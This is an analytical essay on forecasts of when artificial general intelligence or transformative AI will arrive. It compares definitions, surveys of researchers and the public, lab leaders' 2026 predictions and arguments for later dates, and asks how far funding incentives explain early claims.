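# How near people think transformative AI is, and how far funding incentives shape the claims

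## What it means to say that a breakthrough is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The heads of the companies that build the most capable models mostly say that it is a few years away or less. Many researchers, forecasters and members of the public expect it later, and some of them suspect that people predict early dates partly because those predictions attract money. That suspicion is hard to judge because two people who name different years may be forecasting different things.

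In the autumn of 2026, two AI leaders disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A month later Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

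AGI could be said to have arrived in September and to be two years off in October because Brockman and Hassabis meant different things by the term. Earlier in the year, Brockman described an AGI that would still be "jagged", strong at some tasks and oddly weak at others, but would manage almost any intellectual task that a person does at a computer (R&D World, 2026). Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could easily meet Brockman's description but not Hassabis's.

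Definitions do not explain every difference between forecasts. In January 2026 Hassabis gave much the same definition, said that current systems were nowhere near it, and guessed five to ten years. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares that answer with a later, more hopeful one. His definition hardly changed during the year, but his predicted date became several years earlier, so he had changed his mind about AI itself.

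### AGI and its neighbours

Definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits into two conditions, breadth and autonomy. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) compares two executives' definitions. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, required a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI required only one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, by which he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

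Part of the spread in estimates comes from confusing how general a system is with how good it is, two scales that Musser (2026) separates in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford looked mainly at generality and announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. People who also require top human skill in every field use "AGI" to mean a system that does not yet exist.

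*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusion of consensus", in which people who share a word suppose that they share a goal. A date for AGI therefore means little unless the speaker defines the term. OpenAI's own leaders concede that it is vague. Days before the Astra launch, chief executive Sam Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", a remark that Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* contrasted with Brockman's claim. In comments quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that no contract depended on it any longer. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft previously did.

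Surveys of AI researchers often use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The word "every" rules out the jaggedness that Brockman allows, and "more cheaply" adds price, which most definitions of AGI leave out. Some surveys use a weaker wording, which changes the answers.

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of how it performs on tests. Hassabis made a similar comparison in 2025, when he predicted a change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* treated his forecast with some scorn. Forecasters need something they can measure, so they choose a stand-in, such as US economic growth above 5% a year.

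The singularity, the most speculative of these ideas, is a supposed point after which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee events. In May 2026 Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". He then told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that he had chosen some of his terms to provoke governments and economists into preparing. At the time he saw "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers more productive. OpenAI's internal measurements fit that description. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and that humans were still central to the work.

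### One model, several verdicts

On generality alone GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and so were the chatbots of 2023.

The verdict is closer under ARC Prize's definition of AGI. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of how AI copes with novelty, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its ARC-AGI-3 test, a model plays small turn-based games it has never seen and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Earlier in 2026, the leading models failed almost completely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

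That score came from a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model writes down, Astra's best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too. It called the result a major milestone but declined to claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

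"Most economically valuable work" is a harder standard to meet. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. But it lists 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business workflows. Results from outside testers were also mixed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports figures from the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a benchmark of workplace tasks across 44 occupations.

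None of these percentages measures how often Astra could replace a paid worker. The Remote Labor Index comes closer because it uses real freelance projects and measures how often an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% when the index came out to 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the July rate, which predates Astra. Astra would have to more than triple that rate to match professionals on even half of these projects, and the Charter's wording also covers nursing and plumbing.

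HLMI is further off still, because of price. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay the people ARC Prize recruited for comparison for more than a thousand attempts at a game. Hassabis clearly does not count Astra as AGI, since a month after its launch he forecast that AGI was two to three years away. In April he had named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Brockman's belief is defensible under his own loose definition but hard to reconcile with his company's Charter.

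### How to read a forecast

A forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist, which people in the field call a timeline, is most useful as a spread of probability over years. Write F(t) for the chance a forecaster gives to AGI existing by the end of year t. F can only rise as t moves later, and it may never reach 100%, because the forecaster may think that AGI will possibly never come. The median is the year in which F passes 50%. Here is an invented forecaster:

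| By the end of | Chance that AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 12% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2040 | 45% |
| 2045 | 51% |
| 2060 | 65% |
| 2100 | 85% |

Someone who assigns a 25% probability to AGI arriving by 2030 and 55% to it arriving after 2040 can truthfully give one journalist the first figure and tell another that AGI will probably come after 2040. The resulting headlines will present the same person as both a believer and a sceptic.

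A forecaster could plausibly give a 25% chance by 2030 and a median after 2040. Counting from the end of 2026, 25% by 2030 is a chance of about 7% a year, and at that rate the median would fall in 2036. For the median to fall after 2040, the yearly chance has to drop, in this table to about 3% during the 2030s. A forecaster could expect such a drop if present methods will either get there soon, while spending on them is still climbing, or stall and leave the field waiting for a new idea.

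The passage of time alone can also move a median. Suppose our forecaster gave a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and that year ends without AGI or any other new information. The remaining 75% becomes the whole distribution, and half of it lies before the late 2050s, so the median moves there from the mid-2040s. A receding date may therefore reflect honest updating, though it may also be an excuse.

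Headlines can make a small disagreement look large. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought AI able to fully automate AI research would more likely than not arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance a little under 50%. A headline could reduce these forecasts to "2027" and "later", even though the probabilities may differ by only a few percentage points.

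Other forecasts differ even though they concern the same event. In *AI Timelines*, an older discussion, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil each gave a median for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, though each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Erdil also disagreed with Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at the research group Epoch AI, about when US growth would exceed 5% a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives medians of 30 to 35 years or more for Erdil and 10 to 15 for Barnett. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* attributes such gaps to differences over evidence, intuitions and assumptions.

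### Dates, effects and actions

To say that someone "treats AI as close" can mean that the person names an early date, expects large effects on society soon, or acts on either belief by spending money, choosing a career or making a law. People often do one of these without the others.

Huang said that AGI is already here, but he also put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Erdil is nearly the opposite case. In a 2025 interview that discussed an economic transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as someone who expects AGI later than most people in San Francisco who think about AI.

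People can easily confuse when AGI will arrive with when its effects will appear, as happened in an argument among readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. They were discussing a forecast that gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, with AGI defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The forecast included a separate estimate for employment, with AI doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI in its central scenario. One commenter replied that the forecaster, if sincere, should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But someone could sincerely hold exactly this view and still turn down an even-money bet on a collapse by 2028.

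People can act on an early date without thinking it probable, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is less likely than not, but still argues that a good plan has to work whether it arrives then or later. People also act on an early date by spending money. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who expects no AGI this decade, complains that society has made "literally a trillion dollar bet" on its being close.

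### Who is speaking

Lab leaders, the heads and founders of the companies that build the most capable models, supply most of the early dates in the news. Other AI researchers are often more doubtful. Salvaggio cites a poll of 475 of them in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on other subjects, but may not know much about AI. Critics such as Marcus and Salvaggio dispute the dates, and sometimes the goal. The public will live with the results and mostly hears about AGI from the other groups. These groups overlap. Marcus once built and sold an AI company, and Kokotajlo was at OpenAI when he gave his median of four years.

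Any of these speakers may have a stake in what listeners believe about the date. The stake is easiest to see in the lab leaders, whose companies need investment that, as Salvaggio points out, depends on the promise of AGI. A reader commenting on the essay *The case for AGI by 2030* concluded that statements from the heads of AI companies are "a weak data point". The incentive argument extends that thought to everyone who builds or studies AI. They gain money, jobs, standing or influence when others believe that AGI is near, so their early dates are weaker evidence than the same dates from someone with nothing to gain, and listeners should discount them.

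## What the public and the experts expect

Early dates for transformative AI don't come only from people who profit from it, which weakens the argument that funding incentives explain them. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, a sample of ordinary Americans gave much earlier dates than AI researchers did. Surveys since then have produced dates from the late 2020s to the next century, and much of that range comes from how pollsters asked the question.

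### The public's early dates

In 2018, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence* reports median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. GovAI also combined the answers into a single forecast, using the method of a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The public's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, while the researchers' gave a 50% chance by 2061.

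Part of that 35-year gap comes from different definitions. GovAI asked about machines that could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human. The researchers had considered machines that beat all humans at all tasks, which is much harder. GovAI doubted that this could explain so large a difference, and pointed to a 2017 pilot study in which Americans also gave early dates for AI with the intelligence of an average human. But that definition is no stricter than GovAI's, so the pilot cannot show what people would have said about the harder standard.

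GovAI also cites better evidence, a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061 and the median non-expert gave it the same chance by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, not a representative sample of the public, but the result suggests that laypeople did expect human-level AI sooner, perhaps by 20 years rather than 35. Technical training made only a modest difference in GovAI's own sample. The 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median probability of 50% by 2028, close to everyone else's, but were more doubtful about the long run, giving 73% by 2068.

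Later polls have mostly reported how many people hold a view instead of averaging the probabilities they give. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 after giving them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), it reported that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute called the first figure a majority, though it is just under half. It also has a stake in the result, because public belief that superhuman AI is near strengthens its case for strict rules.

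The institute's 49% is the share of people who picked an early date, while GovAI's 54% is the probability that a typical person gave. If every American put the chance of expert-level AI by 2027 at 45%, a poll like the institute's might find nobody who expected it by then.

In another poll from the same year, Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. The institute's five-year question covers nearly the same period, and superhuman AI is a higher bar than AGI by almost any definition. Taken at face value, the polls show twice as many Americans expecting superhuman AI as expecting AGI. If opinion really was that confused, neither figure is much use as a forecast, but differences in the polls' descriptions, answer options and samples must account for most of the gap.

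### Researchers, tasks and occupations

This affects experts too. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time. For the 2023 round, it wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and offered $50 for taking part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

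In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its strict sense, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to exclude tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The aggregate forecast of the 1,714 researchers who answered was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

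The aggregate forecast may not match any one researcher's opinion. Each researcher supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. Suppose one researcher is sure that HLMI will come by 2030 and another is sure that it will not come before 2100. Their average curve reaches 50% in 2030 and stays there for seventy years, though neither researcher would put the probability at 50% in any of those years.

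A separate group of 774 respondents answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. They estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour. The group's forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. But the forecast date for full automation was 69 years later. The survey assigned the questions at random, so a difference in scepticism between the groups cannot explain the gap.

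Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also note that the occupations group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This preparation probably matters, because somebody who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will hesitate to say that all jobs could go by 2047, whereas "every task" brings nothing in particular to mind. This is a guess, but if it is right, the later date reflects more thought about the obstacles and not just the difference in wording.

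The gap has appeared in every round:

| Survey round | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the 2024 round are based on 1,580 respondents and come from Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

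The table is much better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of the date researchers expect. Between 2022 and 2024 the forecast moved earlier under both wordings, by 18 years under one and 66 under the other. But the two columns have always been more than fifty years apart, which is further than the tasks column has moved since 2016. Someone can therefore make researchers sound impatient by quoting 2042 or sceptical by quoting 2098. Another AI Impacts analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the two questions, which at least prevents anyone from picking the more convenient one.

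The predicted date also depends on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while the other half gave probabilities for years fixed by the survey. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, though both were forecasting the same event.

Bias in who responds is a smaller problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives two reasons to doubt the common suspicion that people worried about AI are more likely to answer such surveys. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. One bias that AI Impacts could measure made the forecast date slightly later, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others but were only 84% as likely to respond. According to Portfolio.hu, the 2024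 round probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

The age of the answers matters more, since researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, nearly two years ago. A much smaller survey, which the news site Cybernews conducted among 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, gives some idea of how opinion may have moved since. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and only 3.9% considered it impossible.

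In total, two-thirds saw AGI as already here or at most five years away. Yet 52.4% of the same researchers thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample must have held both views. A researcher can think present methods are not enough and still expect AGI early, if they expect the breakthrough soon. The percentages are rough because the survey had 103 respondents. Cybernews also set a much lower bar than AI Impacts did, because matching a well-trained human at many things is easier than beating everyone at everything for less money.

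### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. LEAP puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. It was designed to make vague opinions checkable, so where possible it asks about quantities that will later be measured. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. According to the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on policy. LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

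In the first three waves, in 2025, the median expert expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. Those are large changes, but far short of machines doing most intellectual work. The experts also disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

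For a disputed question about the general speed of progress, respondents read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most resemble this scenario. But respondents had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

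Panellists with different beliefs can give nearly the same answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. A colleague may be certain that the situation in 2030 will be unclear and that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid". Both would answer close to 23%, but that figure is not either panellist's estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

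The institute asked in this roundabout way so that it could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Nobody will be able to measure in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count votes. One of the report's authors defended the design on these grounds in a reply to the critique. The institute nevertheless corrected its text in late 2025, and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

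The critique also objected to the scenarios. Even under "slow" progress, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Because there was no option for stagnation, respondents may have taken fairly fast progress as the minimum. The report's author answered that "best matching" also covered slower worlds, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come about. Such different readings of the same description are a good reason not to rely much on the 23%, though the panel's forecasts of measurable quantities do not depend on it.

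The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel directly about AGI in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that before 2100 more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

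The experts' median year for AGI, 2050, applies only if the panel does come to agree, though people tend to quote it as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the panel agrees gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of several questions as one person's beliefs, but the adjustment moves the date by more than the difference between experts and superforecasters.

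This question asked for real probabilities, so it avoids the mistake of the first wave. But it asks when experts will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will be built. Experts can disagree about whether a system is AGI, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows. A forecaster who expects the technology in 2045, followed by five years of argument, should answer 2050.

The panel's ratings of AI's importance have also risen over time. In both the first and eighth waves, the institute asked how AI in 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major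 Risks from AI* describes wave 9, which covered catastrophe and cybercrime.

### The forecasts of autumn 2026

In 2025, the heads of AI companies expected transformative AI much sooner than any expert panel did. *Introducing LEAP* collects their statements. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, had written in December 2024 that AI might surpass all humans by 2027 or 2028. Hassabis was more cautious, estimating five to ten years.

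By October 2026 Hassabis had shortened his estimate to two to three years. In late November Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%. The name suggests a lower bar than the full range of human abilities that Hassabis has in mind, so their views may be closer than their dates.

Forecasters outside the companies also moved their predictions earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, every author expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Croxton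 (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Patel, the podcaster, changed his forecast in the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade or more away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. Erdil's forecast is still later than the others', but even he gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert.

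Some early predictions are too vague to compare with these. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI and asks how anyone will score the prediction in a year. As Brockman uses the term, AGI already existed when Benaich published the report.

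Loose definitions cannot explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and LEAP's, though. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them. Yet the project gives the harder feat a 35% to 65% chance by the end of 2027, while LEAP's median expert gives the easier one about 20% by 2039. Delay in reaching agreement on the panel might explain a few years of the gap, but hardly a decade, so the two groups must disagree about AI itself.

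Timing may explain some of that disagreement. LEAP's experts answered in the spring, and the forecasters who moved in November had half a year more evidence, much of it about AI doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures, in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper tentatively extrapolates that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Another round of the same LEAP question would show whether the wider panel draws the same conclusion from this evidence. Until then, it is unknown whether the experts still hold the views they gave in the spring or have moved as the forecasters did.

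### Early dates and slow progress

In polls that ask for a date, the American public looks as impatient as the lab leaders. On LEAP's specific measures it looks like the most sceptical group of all. The public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in only 21%, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The table gives some examples, the last of them from wave 8:

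| Forecast | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| AI's score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2037 |

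The last row uses a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. It is hard to see how AI could work at expert level by 2027, as half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected, and still fail until 2037 at programming tasks that take a person a day.

A forecaster can consistently expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and HLMI to arrive late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* illustrates this with Erdil and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. They differ less over how quickly benchmark scores will rise than over how much those scores reveal about progress towards HLMI. The public expects the reverse, early HLMI and slow benchmark progress, which is harder to defend because a machine that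 can do nearly everything can presumably also do mathematics and programming.

One possible explanation is that these are different groups of Americans. LEAP recruited its public largely from especially engaged participants in earlier research, although the institute weights their answers to match the population. Carelessness does not seem to explain their slower forecasts, since Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less progress than those who had not. It is more telling that LEAP's public expected less progress than the experts on most of the measurable items, but at least as much when the question described future scenarios. On that disputed question, the public's average figure for "rapid" progress was 26%, slightly above the experts' 23%. The question was flawed, but equally so for both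 groups.

The difference between what AI can do and how widely people use it explains another part. Someone might expect driverless cars to work well soon but also expect regulators, insurers and nervous passengers to delay their use for years. That would explain low forecasts for rides and work hours, but not those for FrontierMath or the eight-hour tasks, which don't depend on adoption.

The most likely explanation for the rest is that a specific question gives people a reference point. LEAP told its respondents that generative AI assisted with about 2% of work hours, which makes 10% look like a bold forecast. Questions about AGI have no similar reference point. Someone who has no idea whether machines will match humans within ten years may say "about fifty-fifty" to express that uncertainty, and a forecaster then reads the answer as an early date. GovAI's median of 54% for 2028 looks like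 an example of this. However, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years forecast later dates than those who named the years, so asking for probabilities does not push everyone towards early dates. It may do so mainly for people who have never thought about the matter.

If that is right, the public's early dates are weak evidence against the incentive argument. They would show that disinterested people will call AGI near when a pollster asks, but not that those people have looked at the evidence and reached the lab leaders' conclusion. The public's slower forecasts on specific measures are weak evidence for the argument. Experts may expect more progress than the public because they gain from it or because they know more, and comparing the two groups cannot separate those causes. The superforecasters are more useful, since few of them have careers that depend on AI. They mostly agreed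 with the experts, and expected the eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years before the experts did and nine years before the public.

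## The case that transformative AI is still distant

People who now call transformative AI distant often mean the 2040s rather than the next century. In April 2025, Erdil, who has long given later dates than most forecasters, predicted AGI in 2045 or later, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). His median estimate for full automation is now 2040. Marcus rules out AGI only for this decade.

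Four arguments support later dates for transformative AI. Present methods may lack something essential, test scores may overstate how useful AI is, even very capable AI may take decades to spread through an economy, and "AGI" may not name any definite technology. None of these arguments depends on anyone's motives, financial or otherwise. A result that refutes one may not affect the others.

### What present methods may lack

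Marcus has argued for years that large language models are not a direct route to AGI. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a recent paper by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that language models produce better and better statistical approximations of intelligent output, but that this does not guarantee general intelligence, which means coping flexibly and reliably with unfamiliar situations. They accept that models have solved open problems in mathematics, but deny that success at particular tasks proves general intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons once learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could then sort pictures they had never seen, but that doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly.

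A difference in how people and language models reach their answers matters to a forecast only if it leads to different results. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give an example in which both rated the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often matched, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts anyway. An employee with that habit would need constant checking, which is a reason to expect transformative AI to arrive later.

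Many researchers share the doubt about methods. In a poll for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches would not yield AGI. They were judging a method, so the figure doesn't show when they expect AGI. Labs have also kept inventing training techniques while scaling up, so the progress of 2026 neither confirms nor refutes the majority's view.

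In the same survey, 79% said that public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. That could mean people overestimate AI or underestimate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who chaired that part of the report, thinks public discussion accepts hype too readily, while Henry Kautz, who chaired another part, thinks most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems.

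The mathematical results of 2026 refute the boldest version of the argument, that language models can only reproduce what they have read. In October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, which took an average of about three hours of computing each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The models had no published solutions to memorise. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability hardly extends beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

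Marcus's proposed remedy, neurosymbolic hybrids, has held up better. In these systems, neural networks recognise patterns and conventional programs help with planning and reasoning. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. A hybrid solved a three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model. It solved an unfamiliar four-block version 78% of the time, while the neural models failed. The Riemann proof was produced in a somewhat similar way, because Claude wrote it in Lean, a language in which a conventional program checks every step. But if hybrids are what AI has lacked, labs have already begun to build them, so Marcus's diagnosis gives little support to a late date for transformative AI.

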